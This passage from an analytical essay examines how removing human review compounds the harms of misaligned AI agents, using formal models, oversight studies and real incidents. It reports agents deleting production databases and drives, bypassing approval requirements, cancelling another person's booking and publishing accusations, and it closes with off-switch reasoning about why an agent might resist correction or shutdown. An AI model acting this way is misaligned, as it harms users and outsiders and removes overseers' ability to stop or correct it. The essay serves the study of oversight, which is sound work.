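Removing the checks causes no loss when the goal is complete and a loss of 5.9 when it isn't. This is the interaction between misalignment and lost control that "compounded" implies, although it comes from an invented example, not from data.

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) warned that people who react slowly may lose effective control of a fast machine even though they are free to interfere with it. He imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity, whose owner goes bankrupt on unsold bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. Similarly, *Minimal Oversight* (2026) presents a formal model of delegated AI work that sets a minimum frequency of human review for each stage of a workflow, with more frequent review for stages whose quality drifts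 faster.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives some data on how long agents now run between human contacts. It timed how long the company's coding agent, Claude Code, worked before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted. The median was about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell somewhat. These times are only a rough guide to δ, since some users watch the agent as it works and others may not read the result when it stops.

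Intervals between human checks may lengthen as agents need less help. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, OpenAI estimates that in October 2026 its agents finished 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours without human intervention, up from 23% in March. An agent that works faster than a person makes more changes in each minute it goes unchecked.

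### Improvement without reaching the best result

Proposition 4 guarantees improvement but not the best outcome. The guarantee ends when the J + 1 most sensitive attributes are equally sensitive, which can happen before the best outcome is reached. Suppose the recommender's attributes are at (3, 3, 3, 8.54), with utility 17.5, and the goal can include only two of them. The person wants the agent to take resources from the fourth attribute, but if they reward the first two, the agent could just as well take resources from the third, which is worth as much to the person as the first two.

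The method in Proposition 5 removes this problem by combining checks with the earlier protection, in which the agent leaves every unmentioned attribute unchanged. At each check, the person puts the most and least sensitive attributes into the goal and freezes the rest. Starting from (2, 2, 6, 6), the agent first trades revenue against diversity until both are 5.48, raising utility to 18.95. It then trades engagement against well-being until both are 4.47, raising utility to 19.90. Two more rounds even out the remaining differences, raising utility to 19.95 and then 20. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this process always converges to the best possible state if utility and the resource limit have suitably smooth, curved shapes. They acknowledge that each half of the method would be hard to implement on its own.

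### Harmful steps that get through

The recommender changes the world smoothly, but many agents act in separate steps, such as placing an order or deleting a file. An illustrative calculation with invented rates shows what checks can do there. Suppose 1 step in 1,000 is harmful and each step is independent of the others. The probability that a task of n steps contains at least one harmful step is

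1 − 0.999ⁿ

which is 63% for 1,000 steps. Now suppose someone checks every step before it takes effect and catches 90% of the harmful ones, again independently. One step in 10,000 is then both harmful and missed, and the probability that at least one gets through falls to 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 9.5%.

| Steps in the task | At least one harmful step, no checks | At least one gets past the checks |
|---|---|---|
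| 100 | 9.5% | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | Over 99.9% | 63% |

Checks of this quality let an agent run ten times as many steps at the same risk. If tasks then become ten times longer, the risk returns to its level before the checks were added.

Real steps are not independent, and *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents on long tasks, calls this kind of calculation a useful null model, not a confirmed law. The survey finds that long runs tend either to go well or to derail badly. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, suggested that agents fail at a constant rate for each minute the task would take a human, so doubling a task's length squares the probability of success. Ord has since concluded that the rate probably falls as a task goes on. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) argues that success rates across different tasks cannot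 show whether it does. If some tasks are much harder than others, agents fail the hard ones early and the easy ones remain, so the average failure rate falls even when the rate within each task is constant. All this work measures failure to finish a task, not harm.

Steps also depend on one another because later ones build on earlier mistakes. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a simulated software company that needed to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some code was stored. It renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply.

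Wang and colleagues traced where the error began in 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems. The typical error entered 18% of the way through, and the median gap before its effect became visible was 67% of the run. In 72% of the runs, evidence against the mistake appeared before the failure, but in most of those no agent acted on it. Something flagged a problem in 31% of the runs, but no response removed the error. A language model annotated the runs, and the sample contains only failures, so it doesn't show how often agents recover. The timings suggest that a check halfway through a run would often come after the error but before its consequences. If harmful steps cluster in this way, fewer tasks go wrong than the 63% implies, but those that do cause more harm than it implies.

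### Why checkers miss the same things

The 9.5% figure also assumes that the checker's misses are unrelated to the agent's mistakes. Suppose the bakery owner has a second AI agent with the same instructions review the first one's orders. Neither agent has a rule about allergens, so the reviewer may catch nearly every misread quantity and still approve the almond flour every time. For that kind of harm the figure stays at 63%, and adding more reviewers with the same gap would not lower it.

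A second reviewer helps only by catching harmful steps that the first one misses. For example, an agent might take 1,000 steps, each with a 0.1% chance of being harmful, and have two reviewers that each catch 90% of harmful steps. If the reviewers' misses are independent, the probability that at least one harmful step gets past both is about 1%. If the second reviewer misses half of the harmful steps that the first misses, the probability is 4.9%. If it misses all of them, the probability is 9.5%, the same as with one reviewer.

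AI models share many of their mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, while chance alone would give a third. The overlap was greater between more accurate models, even when different companies had built them. When Kim and colleagues used one model to grade others, it overrated the weaker ones because it marked wrong answers as correct if it would have given the same answers. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that errors become more alike as models become more capable.

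Adding more models may therefore help very little. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), the errors of small models on estimation questions overlapped so much that 30 models were equivalent to about 1.65 independent ones. Asking a model to check itself can also fail. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) found that models often failed to correct an error in their own output that they would correct if it came from somebody else.

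These studies used questions and estimates, not harmful actions, so their percentages cannot be used directly in the calculation. They still give a reason to include people among the checkers, even when people are no more accurate than models, because people are likely to be wrong about different things. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three leading models, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters.

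### Three meanings of "compounded"

Mitchell and colleagues do not specify how full autonomy compounds the harms of misalignment, and the word could mean three different things.

Giving up human checks could let more harmful acts through. The step-by-step calculation supports this, provided the checks were effective. Removing a check that catches 90% of harmful steps multiplies the number that get through by ten for any agent, aligned or not, but it adds more harmful steps for an agent that takes them more often. Over a 1,000-step task, the average number that get through rises from 0.001 to 0.01 for an agent with 1 harmful step in 100,000, and from 0.1 to 1 for an agent with 1 in 1,000.

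It could also mean that each wrong turn does more damage because nobody stops what follows. The check-interval model supports this meaning best. The recommender's owners lose 0.5 in the first hour after the peak and 3.5 in the second, though neither the agent nor its goal changes. In the bakery, the same flour harms more people if it goes into three days' bread instead of one day's.

It could also mean that the misalignment itself grows, which the model only partly supports. The agent's goal never changes, so the model doesn't show that an agent left alone acquires worse goals. But the fixed goal is a good guide to what people want at hour 1 and a bad one at hour 5. If misalignment means the gap between what the agent does and what people want, it grows until somebody updates the goal.

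Evidence for the stronger claim, that the agent's own aims get worse, has to come from other sources. *The Horizon Gap* describes one way this could happen. Agents on long tasks summarise their earlier work to save space, and a summary made to keep whatever helps with the task may drop a safety rule that has not yet come up. Mitchell and colleagues, discussing accuracy, suggest another way. They expect errors to cascade in agents that take many steps, and warn that unbounded inaccuracies in fully autonomous agents could lead to outcomes "wholly unaligned with human goals". The check-interval model does not cover this, because its agent never makes a mistake in pursuing its goal.

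### What the model assumes about the person

An off switch is little use to someone who lacks the information to know when to press it. The person in the model has that information because they see the true state of the world at every check. The recommender's owners saw only the reward, so hourly checks would have given them no reason to stop it. Wiener compared this kind of failure to ataxia, in which a patient with sound muscles cannot stand because the brain gets no information about the body's position.

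The person also has to know what they value. To apply Theorem 3, they must rank every attribute by sensitivity, including those left out of the goal. A baker who has never thought about allergens could read every order and still approve the flour. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell leave uncertain preferences, limits on human rationality and disagreement between several people to future work. Such disagreement would matter for a recommender, whose owners and users may want different things.

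The person also has to act in time. In the model, switching the agent off stops all change at once, and nothing irreversible happens between checks. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) notes that if an agent asks about an irreversible action after taking it, the exchange is "notification rather than control". *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) adds that if an agent keeps working while it waits for approval, a refusal may come after the agent has already built on the disputed action. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the actions it sampled were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer, but a person has to check those before the agent takes them. The agent in the model also obeys, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell note that their solution depends on it not hindering the person's attempts to change its goal.

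Finally, checks in the model have no downside, so shorter intervals are always at least as safe. This can fail with real reviewers. In the simulations of *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), sending more decisions to a reviewer who gets tired made the outcome less safe. *Cadence* (2026) tested different intervals using a language model that reviewed a coding agent's work and gave it advice. On 155 tasks that the agent had failed without a monitor, it solved 23.87% with a review every 3 steps and 14.19% with a review every 15. On the 145 tasks it had solved alone, more frequent advice made it do worse. The reviewer was not a person, and the experiment measured solved tasks, not prevented harm. But the results suggest that the best interval depends on whether a run is going well, which the person choosing the interval doesn't know in advance.

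## What changes when deployed agents act without review

The recommender and the bakery's purchasing agent are invented. Most of the evidence about agents that companies and households use comes from incident reports, which people submit to public databases after something goes wrong. In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied 695 of these incidents to learn how failures change as agents become more autonomous. They found the same kinds of failure at low and high autonomy, but autonomy changed the form a failure took, how far it reached and whether anyone could undo it.

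### How the study sorted 695 incidents

Wang, Zhu and colleagues drew the incidents from the AIAAIC repository (2,249 records) and the AI Incident Database (1,505 records) as they stood on 17 June 2026. They searched both for the names of 98 agent products, for an "agentic" tag, and for the words "agent" and "bot" in titles. After removing duplicates, they had 950 candidates. They discarded 255 because the case involved no real agent, nothing had gone wrong, or the harm did not arise between an agent and the people around it.

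They also tested the search by reading 280 of the 2,775 records it had passed over, and found 23 that belonged in the study, all of which fit the existing categories. That rate suggests the search missed about 230 incidents in total, and that the 695 in the study are roughly three quarters of the relevant cases in the two databases.

Two researchers then coded each incident by people's role at the moment of failure. In the 453 incidents in the low band, the user steered or shared the work and was present for everything the agent contributed. In the 242 incidents in the high band, the agent made decisions and acted on them itself, and the user only handed over the task, approved proposals or looked at the results.

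To test the coding, both researchers coded the same 139 incidents independently and compared results using Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) ÷ (1 − p_e)

where p_o is the share of cases on which the coders agree and p_e is the share on which they would agree by luck. For the autonomy band, κ was 0.95. If the sample had the same mix of low and high cases as the whole, luck alone would give about 55% agreement, so the coders must have agreed on about 98% of cases. For the 12 failure modes, κ ranged from 0.74 to 0.93.

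| Failure mode | What goes wrong | Low autonomy | High autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear agent role | People do not know that they are dealing with an AI, or in what capacity it acts | 63 | 25 |
| Unclear provenance | People cannot tell where information came from or whether anyone checked it | 184 | 40 |
| Limited visibility | People cannot see what the agent is doing, has done or will do next | 19 | 19 |
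| Insufficient control | People cannot easily pause, redirect or limit the agent | 45 | 36 |
| Boundary violation | The agent goes beyond what the user thought they had delegated | 170 | 91 |
| Failure goes undetected | Nobody notices an error before it affects later actions or other people | 114 | 38 |
| No timely intervention | The failure is visible, but nobody has a real chance to stop it before it takes effect | 6 | 54 |
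| Intervention or handoff failure | Somebody tries to stop the agent or take over, and the attempt fails | 25 | 17 |
| No effective repair | People cannot undo the action, correct the result or get a remedy | 22 | 20 |
| Accumulated behavioural drift | Over repeated use, the agent's behaviour moves away from its role or the user's wishes | 43 | 13 |
| Overextension of delegated authority | Access that a user granted for one purpose carries over to others | 16 | 28 |
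| Unhealthy dependency | People come to rely on the agent for support, judgement or tasks they used to handle | 49 | 5 |

One incident can show several modes, so the total of 1,142 counts some incidents more than once. All 12 modes appear in both bands, partly because of how the researchers built the list. They derived the modes from a set of mostly low-autonomy incidents, and they acknowledge that a set weighted towards autonomous agents might have produced different categories.

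### Why the counts are not rates

The row most skewed towards high autonomy is "no timely intervention", with 54 high-autonomy cases and 6 low-autonomy ones. Wang, Zhu and colleagues say the direction of this difference fits their account of how autonomy works, but they warn against using the counts to infer how common the failure is. The databases record what the press and the public reported, and don't count the tasks that went well. If people ran nine times as many tasks at high autonomy as at low, these counts would mean the two failure rates were equal.

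The definitions also produce some of the gap. A user who is involved at each step will usually have a chance to object, so a failure that leaves no such chance is likely to fall in the high band. But the bands are an imperfect measure of supervision. In one low-autonomy case, Apple Intelligence sent a phone notification that nobody had reviewed, announcing the winner of a darts championship before the final had been played. In another, an Amazon Alexa played loud music at 2 a.m. in the flat of a German man who was away from home, until the police went in and unplugged it. The coders agreed on almost every case, but that doesn't mean the low band contains only supervised systems.

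A bigger problem for any comparison is that the study excludes cases in which the agent caused no failure or harm, so it misses the harm that review prevented. If the bakery owner reads the order for almond flour and refuses it, nobody reports an incident. The low-autonomy cases in the study are therefore only the ones that human involvement failed to prevent.

Reporting is also uneven. MIT, which publishes an automated classification of the AI Incident Database, notes that the data carry some sampling bias because reporting is voluntary. The incidents run from 2016 to 2026, and the high-autonomy ones fall mostly in the later years, so the comparison is partly between older and newer products.

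Harm can be severe even when a system has little autonomy. In one such case, a 14-year-old boy died by suicide after a ten-month attachment to a Character.AI companion chatbot. A lawsuit alleges that the chatbot fuelled his attachment. In another, a 76-year-old man with cognitive impairment died while travelling to an address that a chatbot had given him. Both systems only produced conversation, so a rule requiring human approval of an agent's actions would not have applied to them.

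### Speed and reach

The individual cases are more informative than the counts because they show which power people lacked when they needed it. The cases come from press coverage and database entries, many of them hedged with "reportedly" or "allegedly", so the details are less certain than they would be in a technical log.

A coding agent made by Cursor deleted PocketOS's production database, the one its live service used, and every volume-level backup in about nine seconds. The agent had been doing a routine task on a staging system, which developers use for testing. It deleted the data with an access token from Railway, the hosting provider, that someone had issued for managing web domains. The token could also delete production data, though nothing made this apparent. The agent's output afterwards included the line "I violated every principle I was given". A language model generates such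 an explanation in the same way as any other text, so it is weak evidence about the cause.

Under Proposition 4 of the check-interval model, a faster agent needs more frequent checks, but in a case like this no realistic interval is short enough. A person who looked at the screen once a minute would most likely have looked before the agent started or after it finished. An approval step before the deletion command, or a token that could not delete anything, could have protected the data.

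A financial services firm also required no approval before its reconciliation agent exported customer records. Somebody sent the agent a request phrased as routine administration, and it exported 45,000 records. The firm's system logged the export only after the data had left. This was misuse, but the missing check would have mattered just as much if the agent had exported the records unprompted.

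An unreviewed error can also spread by copying. An agent from Lovable, whose software builds apps for its users, wrote a login check with reversed logic that blocked authorized users and let in unauthorized ones. Nothing in the process of building and publishing an app caught the error. More than 170 apps shipped with it, and one of them exposed 18,697 user records. Among the low-autonomy cases, the nearest equivalent is a report that the consultancy Deloitte wrote for an Australian government department for A$440,000. It contained invented references and a made-up quotation from a court judgment, which an academic outside the firm found after publication. Those errors were confined to one document that a reader could check.

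### Stops and limits that failed

A director of alignment at Meta watched an agent built on the software OpenClaw begin to delete the contents of her Gmail inbox. She sent repeated stop commands from her phone, but none worked, and the agent irreversibly deleted more than 200 emails before she could get to her computer and end the process.

When an Australian telecommunications company's incident-management bot sent out field technicians by mistake, staff tried to stop it, but it kept dispatching more. Stopping it would not have recalled the technicians already on the road. A journalist also failed to redirect Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. It kept writing declarations of love to him while he tried for two hours to get it to return to ordinary searches, but he could close the window at any time, and nothing outside the conversation had changed.

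Limits set in advance also failed. In July 2025, a company founder declared a freeze on code and actions and repeatedly told Replit's coding agent to make no changes, but the agent deleted his production database. Wang, Zhu and colleagues distinguish here between an instruction and a boundary. A ban typed into a prompt is one of many inputs that shape what the agent does next, whereas a permission setting that blocks the delete command works whatever the agent plans to do.

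Even a real boundary can fail if the agent gets around it with somebody else's permissions. Amazon normally requires two people to approve changes to its production systems. In December 2025, an engineer at AWS, the company's cloud business, assigned a bug to Kiro, Amazon's coding agent. Kiro inherited the engineer's elevated access, which let it bypass that requirement. Kiro deleted the environment to recreate it, and an AWS service in mainland China went offline for roughly 13 hours. It was at least the second disruption of this kind within months, and Amazon tightened its review requirements only afterwards.

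This system had human review on paper, and an audit that checked only for an approval step would have passed it. But approval depended on who was requesting the change, and the agent had gained the standing of a person who was no longer making the decision.

The controls that worked were often blunt. Figma disabled an entire feature of its design tool after it produced close copies of Apple's Weather app. Microsoft responded to the Bing conversations by limiting the length of sessions. Wang, Zhu and colleagues conclude that people need controls between full delegation and switching an agent off, and that few products offer them.

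### Damage that nobody could undo

In the check-interval model, the agent can reverse everything it did, so a person who arrives late can still change its goal and recover the loss. Deployed agents can't always reverse their actions. A user asked Google's Antigravity agent to delete the temporary files in one project's cache, and it ran a command that deleted an entire drive partition. The command bypassed the recycle bin, and attempts to recover the files largely failed.

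The PocketOS agent deleted the database along with the backups needed to restore it. A review after such a deletion can still limit further damage, but it can't recover the lost data.

Repairs can also fail when a system has little autonomy, but for different reasons. Microsoft's Copilot falsely described a German journalist as the perpetrator of crimes he had reported on. Microsoft removed the result, but within three days Copilot was producing false claims about him again. In principle, the company could have corrected the system at any point, and the information needed to do so still existed.

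Wang, Zhu and colleagues argue that designers cannot add an undo button afterwards, because undoing an action depends on what the action left intact. On this view, preserving the ability to undo requires restricting which operations an agent may perform without approval. If the delete command had moved files to the recycle bin, the Antigravity incident would have been only a nuisance.

### Harm to people outside the task

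Agents sometimes harm people who have never used them. In one 2026 case, an agent using a gym's booking system took away another member's place, and the published accounts differ on why.

According to Wang, Zhu and colleagues, who cite the AI Incident Database, the agent removed another member from a waiting list while testing what it could do through the booking system's programming interface. When someone asked it to undo this, it said it could not restore the member's place. The Turkish news agency Anadolu describes what appears to be the same case as deliberate queue-jumping. In its account, an Australian man asked the agent to get him into a heavily booked Pilates class, and the agent hacked the booking system, booked further ahead than the rules allowed, and cancelled another customer's reservation to move him up the waiting list.

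The member lost a place in both versions, but the agent failed differently in each. If the agent was only testing the system, the removal was a careless side effect that did nothing for the user. In Anadolu's version, removing the member helped achieve the goal, and a more capable agent with the same goal might do it again with less chance of anyone noticing. Only Anadolu's version is a clear case of the incomplete goals that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell model, because the goal left out fairness to other customers.

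Experts interviewed by Anadolu saw the case that way. Bruce Schneier, a security expert at Harvard Kennedy School, called it "a perfect example" of a system that does what someone wants, but in a way they did not want. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, agreed that such incidents illustrate an alignment problem but cautioned against treating each one as evidence of "rogue AI".

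An agent can also harm an outsider's reputation. In one case, a volunteer maintainer of a software project rejected a contribution from an autonomous coding agent because an AI had generated it. The agent then searched for information about him and published a post accusing him of discriminatory gatekeeping. Its task was to contribute code, and the maintainer had never agreed to deal with it.

### How many of these agents were misaligned

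On the broad definition, most of these incidents were cases of misalignment, because the agents' behaviour departed from what people wanted. Their causes differ, though, and it helps to imagine how a more capable agent with the same goal would have acted. A more capable Antigravity agent would have cleared the cache and left the drive alone, so that incident looks like a lack of skill, as does Lovable's reversed login check. The export of customer records was misuse. The gym case, as Anadolu reported it, is misalignment in the narrower sense.

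The incidents therefore support a more general claim than the one by Mitchell and colleagues: when nobody reviews an agent's actions, failures of any kind can take effect faster, reach more people and become harder to reverse, whatever their cause. The categories in the 695-incident study are not designed to show whether this is worse for misaligned agents than for clumsy ones.

### Who stood between the system and the people it harmed

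Allmendinger and colleagues built a larger collection of 9,001 incidents from the same two databases and the OECD's monitor of news reports. They matched 1,901 of these to the risk disclosures of companies registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Their coding instructions include a question directly relevant to review: "Who stood between the system's act and the people it harmed?"

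The possible answers are the OECD's four levels of action autonomy, plus "unknown" for cases where the reports lack this information. Under the instructions, the person harmed never counts as the human in the loop. An organisation counts only if a person there reviews each case, so an automatic threshold that applies to every decision is not human review.

These rules give different results from the two bands of Wang, Zhu and colleagues, especially for chatbots. Users of the companion app Replika complained that it continued to make sexual advances after they objected. Wang, Zhu and colleagues measure how much the agent does between human contributions, so they code this as low autonomy because the user takes part in every exchange. Allmendinger and colleagues consider whether anybody could have protected the person harmed, so their rules place a message that reaches and harms its recipient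 without review at the highest level of autonomy. Anyone who combined the two studies without noticing this difference would count the same event at opposite ends of the scale.

The second question is closer to ceding control because it concerns whose control was missing. The paper's main findings are about what companies disclose, so they do not establish whether unreviewed acts do more harm. But its released data set records both the level of autonomy and the type of harm, from reputational damage to death, so researchers could compare the two. They would first need to test how reliable the autonomy labels are, because AI models assigned them. The paper gives agreement figures for other individual labels, such as the type of risk and the company involved, but not for autonomy.

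Such a comparison would still leave out the number of runs without incidents. So it could show that deaths or financial losses make up a larger share of unreviewed incidents than of reviewed ones, but not how much risk a person takes on by turning review off.

### What would show that missing review caused the harm

The AI Incident Database accepts a case if the harm probably would not have happened in substantially the same way without the AI system. Judging whether giving up control also made a difference means asking whether the harm would have happened if the same agent had needed to wait for a person's approval.

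It is sometimes fairly clear that review would have helped. A journalist asked OpenAI's Operator agent to find cheap eggs nearby, and it bought a dozen for about $31 on his card. Wang, Zhu and colleagues point out that a version that could only report what it found would have given him a list. If the agent had instead asked permission to spend $31 on eggs, he could have judged the request at a glance. It is harder to say whether review would have helped with PocketOS, because an approval request that gave only the technical name of a storage volume might have looked routine to the person reading it.

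Reports seldom contain the details needed to settle such questions. According to Wang, Zhu and colleagues, neither of their two databases records how autonomously the agent ran or how many steps it took between the last human input and the harm. The databases also leave out whether the agent had to stop for approval, whether anyone could undo the result, and who suffered the harm.

Agents may also go outside their permitted scope because they cannot complete their task within it. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (2026) audited 22 incidents, some from laboratory tests, in which agents exceeded their scope. In six, the agent could not have completed its task otherwise. The reports on nine others do not specify whether it could have. If the task was impossible within the permitted scope, the person who set it contributed to the failure, and the absence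 of review may be only part of the explanation.

The definition of an agent can also make it hard to study the effect of supervision. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal study of how people can halt AI agents, coded 1,400 cases from the AI Incident Database. It counts a system as agentic only if it pursues an objective over several steps and acts on the world "with limited human supervision". That definition suits a study of stopping agents, but a set of agents that all have little supervision cannot show what more supervision would have done.

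An experiment could avoid these problems. Wang, Zhu and colleagues propose holding the model and the task fixed and varying only the set-up. To test compounding, researchers would also have to vary the goal. They would give the same agent either a complete goal or an incomplete one, run it with and without an approval step, and measure the average harm H in each of the four groups:

compounding = [H(incomplete, no review) − H(incomplete, review)] − [H(complete, no review) − H(complete, review)]

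The first bracket is the harm that review prevents when the goal is incomplete, and the second is the harm it prevents when the goal is complete. If review prevents the same amount of harm in both cases, the result is zero and there is no compounding, even though review is worth having. In the recommender example from the check-interval model, the first bracket is 5.9 and the second is 0.

If harms are rare, this would take many tasks. Suppose that 1% of tasks end in serious harm without review and 0.1% with it. A standard calculation shows that researchers would need roughly 1,050 tasks in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Measuring compounding would take even more tasks, because it requires comparing two such differences. People would also have to do the reviewing. Researchers could use fewer tasks if they planted hazards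 in them, so that every run provides a test.

*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) examined how people oversee an agent and analyzed 71 task instances with silent defects, which are errors that produce no warning. In one example, the refund logic was wrong. To succeed, a participant had to notice the defect, get it corrected and verify the new version. Some participants did not complete these steps even when they had evidence in front of them that revealed a defect. Their oversight improved in the second round. The study did not compare reviewed with unreviewed agents, but it suggests that the benefit of an approval step depends heavily on what the reviewer does. For example, removing a reviewer who would have approved the faulty refund logic anyway would not change the outcome.

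Systems with similar accuracy can also need different amounts of review. Wang, Wen and colleagues, in their work on where errors enter long tasks, cite a test in which two systems working alone differed by only 0.3 percentage points in accuracy. To reach the same reliability target of 76%, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's. A company that chose between them on unsupervised accuracy would not know that one needed about a third more human review.

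Most deployed systems may still have fairly frequent contact with people. A survey of 86 of them, which Wang, Wen and colleagues also cite, found that 68% ran at most ten steps before a person intervened. But the Operator agent spent its user's money in a single unrequested purchase, so the number of steps is a poor measure of risk unless one also knows what the agent is allowed to do at each step.

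### Who answers for the harm

Wang, Zhu and colleagues observe that when agents act without review, the person who delegates the task, the person harmed and the person who must repair the damage are often different people. If the bakery owner orders the wrong flour herself, by contrast, she made the choice and knows whom to compensate. In the Kiro incident, an engineer assigned the bug, and people in China who had never dealt with the agent lost a service. In the gym case, the man with the agent stood to gain a place in the class, and the member who lost one had no way to object beforehand.

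Wang, Zhu and colleagues argue that when a failure depends on what people could see, stop or undo, part of the responsibility belongs to whoever configured the deployment. This seems right, but several parties may share that job. At PocketOS, Cursor supplied the agent, Anthropic made the model it ran on (Claude Opus 4.6), Railway supplied the token system, and PocketOS used the agent and the tokens. The person who started the task chose to delegate it, but did not necessarily know that a token for managing domains could also delete the database and its backups. If nobody had told them, it is hard to hold them fully responsible for giving the agent that power.

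Legal categories do not always match these roles. The EU's AI Act distinguishes the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market, from the deployer, which uses it under its own authority. Allmendinger and colleagues note that a person who uses an AI system privately is not a deployer. If the gym incident had happened in the EU, the man who sent the agent to book his class would therefore have been neither provider nor deployer. The Act's duties for deployers would not have applied to him, though he might still have been liable under other law.

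Companies' public disclosures give some indication of whether they acknowledge such harms, although they do not measure legal liability. For half of the 1,901 incidents, the company had not disclosed that type of risk beforehand and did not do so in its next filing. Companies reported the incident itself in only 33 cases (1.7%). Companies that had provided the system had disclosed the type of risk beforehand in 58% of incidents, compared with 24% for companies that had only deployed somebody else's system. The lower rate among deployers matters because they often decide whether a person reviews an agent's actions.

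Allmendinger and colleagues suggest that harms enter these filings mainly when someone can make the company pay for them. Filings covered the risk type in 67% of system failures, which include errors and security breaches. They covered only 2% of harms to society at large, such as disinformation, where no single person has an obvious claim. US law requires companies to disclose what matters to investors, so an omission does not necessarily mean a company broke a rule.

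People harmed by a company's AI agent might learn little about the harm from the company's filings. In April 2026, hackers persuaded Meta's AI support assistant to link other people's Instagram accounts to new email addresses, and took the accounts over. The victims included ordinary users and the retailer Sephora. Meta had both built and deployed the assistant, so it was clearly the company responsible for the system. In its next quarterly filing, Meta said more about the risks of AI agents but, according to Allmendinger and colleagues, did not acknowledge that the risk had already materialised.

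## Why a misaligned agent may work against correction

One assumption of the check-interval model is that an agent lets a person stop it or change its goal, but an agent with the wrong goal may have a reason to prevent this. Suppose the bakery's purchasing agent earns its reward only by cutting costs, and the owner is about to forbid flour from lines that also handle nuts. The new rule will exclude the cheapest mill, so it makes the future worse by the agent's present goal. An agent that plans far enough ahead could therefore raise its expected reward by keeping the owner from adding the rule.

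Shutdown is worse still by that measure, because an agent that is off cuts no costs. The argument doesn't assume that the agent fears death or values survival. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) repeats the computer scientist Stuart Russell's example of a robot that has to fetch coffee and can't do it if it is dead. Staying on is an "instrumental" goal, meaning it is useful for reaching some other goal. Money and access to other systems are also useful for many goals. Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different goals will tend to pursue the same few useful things.

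A misaligned goal gives an agent's owner a reason to intervene and the agent a reason to avoid the intervention. This conflict is the usual explanation of how misalignment could lead to active loss of control. An agent with a harmless goal would also achieve less if somebody switched it off, but people have little reason to do so. Researchers call an agent "corrigible" if it accepts correction and shutdown, and much of the theory is about what would make an agent corrigible when its goal gives it a reason to resist.

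### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues asked when an agent does better by leaving its off switch alone. They modeled this as a game between a human and a robot, in which the robot moves first. The robot can act at once and bypass the human, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to allow it or switch the robot off. The robot aims to do what is best for the human but is unsure what that is.

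Here is an illustration with invented numbers. The purchasing agent is considering an order that is worth +10 to the owner with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Its three options have these expected values:

- Act at once: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−10) = 2
- Ask an owner who never errs: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6
- Switch itself off: 0

Asking works best because the owner stops all the bad orders and no good ones. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that asking a perfectly rational person is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the agent thinks the action could be either good or bad.

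Real owners make mistakes. If she gives the wrong answer with probability e, whichever kind of order it is, asking is worth

0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 + 0.4 × e × (−10) = 6 − 10e

Asking is worth more than 2 as long as e is below 0.4. If the owner answers by tossing a coin, e is 0.5 and asking is worth only 1. The agent then learns nothing about the order from her answer, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare such a shutdown to a lightning strike.

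The threshold of 0.4 is also the probability that the order is bad. More generally, if the agent gives probability p to the order being good, and p is at least one half, acting is worth 20p − 10 and asking is worth 10p − 10e. Asking is better when

e < 1 − p

In other words, the agent should ask only if the owner is less likely to be wrong than it is. With an owner who errs 5% of the time, the values are as follows:

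| Agent's probability that the order is good | Value of acting | Value of asking | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2 | 5.5 | Ask |
| 0.9 | 8 | 8.5 | Ask |
| 0.95 | 9 | 9 | Equal |
| 0.99 | 9.8 | 9.4 | Act |
| 1 | 10 | 9.5 | Act |

The last row shows why an agent that is certain of its goal gains nothing by deferring to its owner. It assumes she can't tell it anything new about the goal, so it expects deferring to be worse than acting on its own if she might make a mistake, and no better if she never does.

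The paper's own version lets the agent's estimate of the action's value follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The advantage of asking over the next best option is then

Δ = σ² × E[π′] − |μ| × Pr(C)

Here π is the probability that the person allows the action, and E[π′] is the average rate at which that probability rises as the action gets better for her. Pr(C) is the probability that she overrules the agent's best guess. The first term is what the agent gains from her judgement, which shrinks to zero as the agent's uncertainty does. The second is what the agent would lose if she overruled it at random.

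Deferring isn't always right. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, where offering the child a big red off switch would be irresponsible. The car has fairly good information about what it should do, and the child is a poor judge of it.

The game assumes that the robot aims to serve the human, but the purchasing agent aims to save money. Suppose ordering the almond-line flour earns it a guaranteed reward of 10, and the owner, when asked, refuses 40% of such orders because she notices the allergen warning. The agent then earns 6 on average if it asks and 10 if it orders without asking. Her refusals are all correct, but they lower the agent's reward just as mistaken refusals would. An agent with a fixed proxy objective is therefore in the same position as the agent that is certain what the human wants, however little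 its designers know about what people want.

### When the agent's uncertainty is wrong

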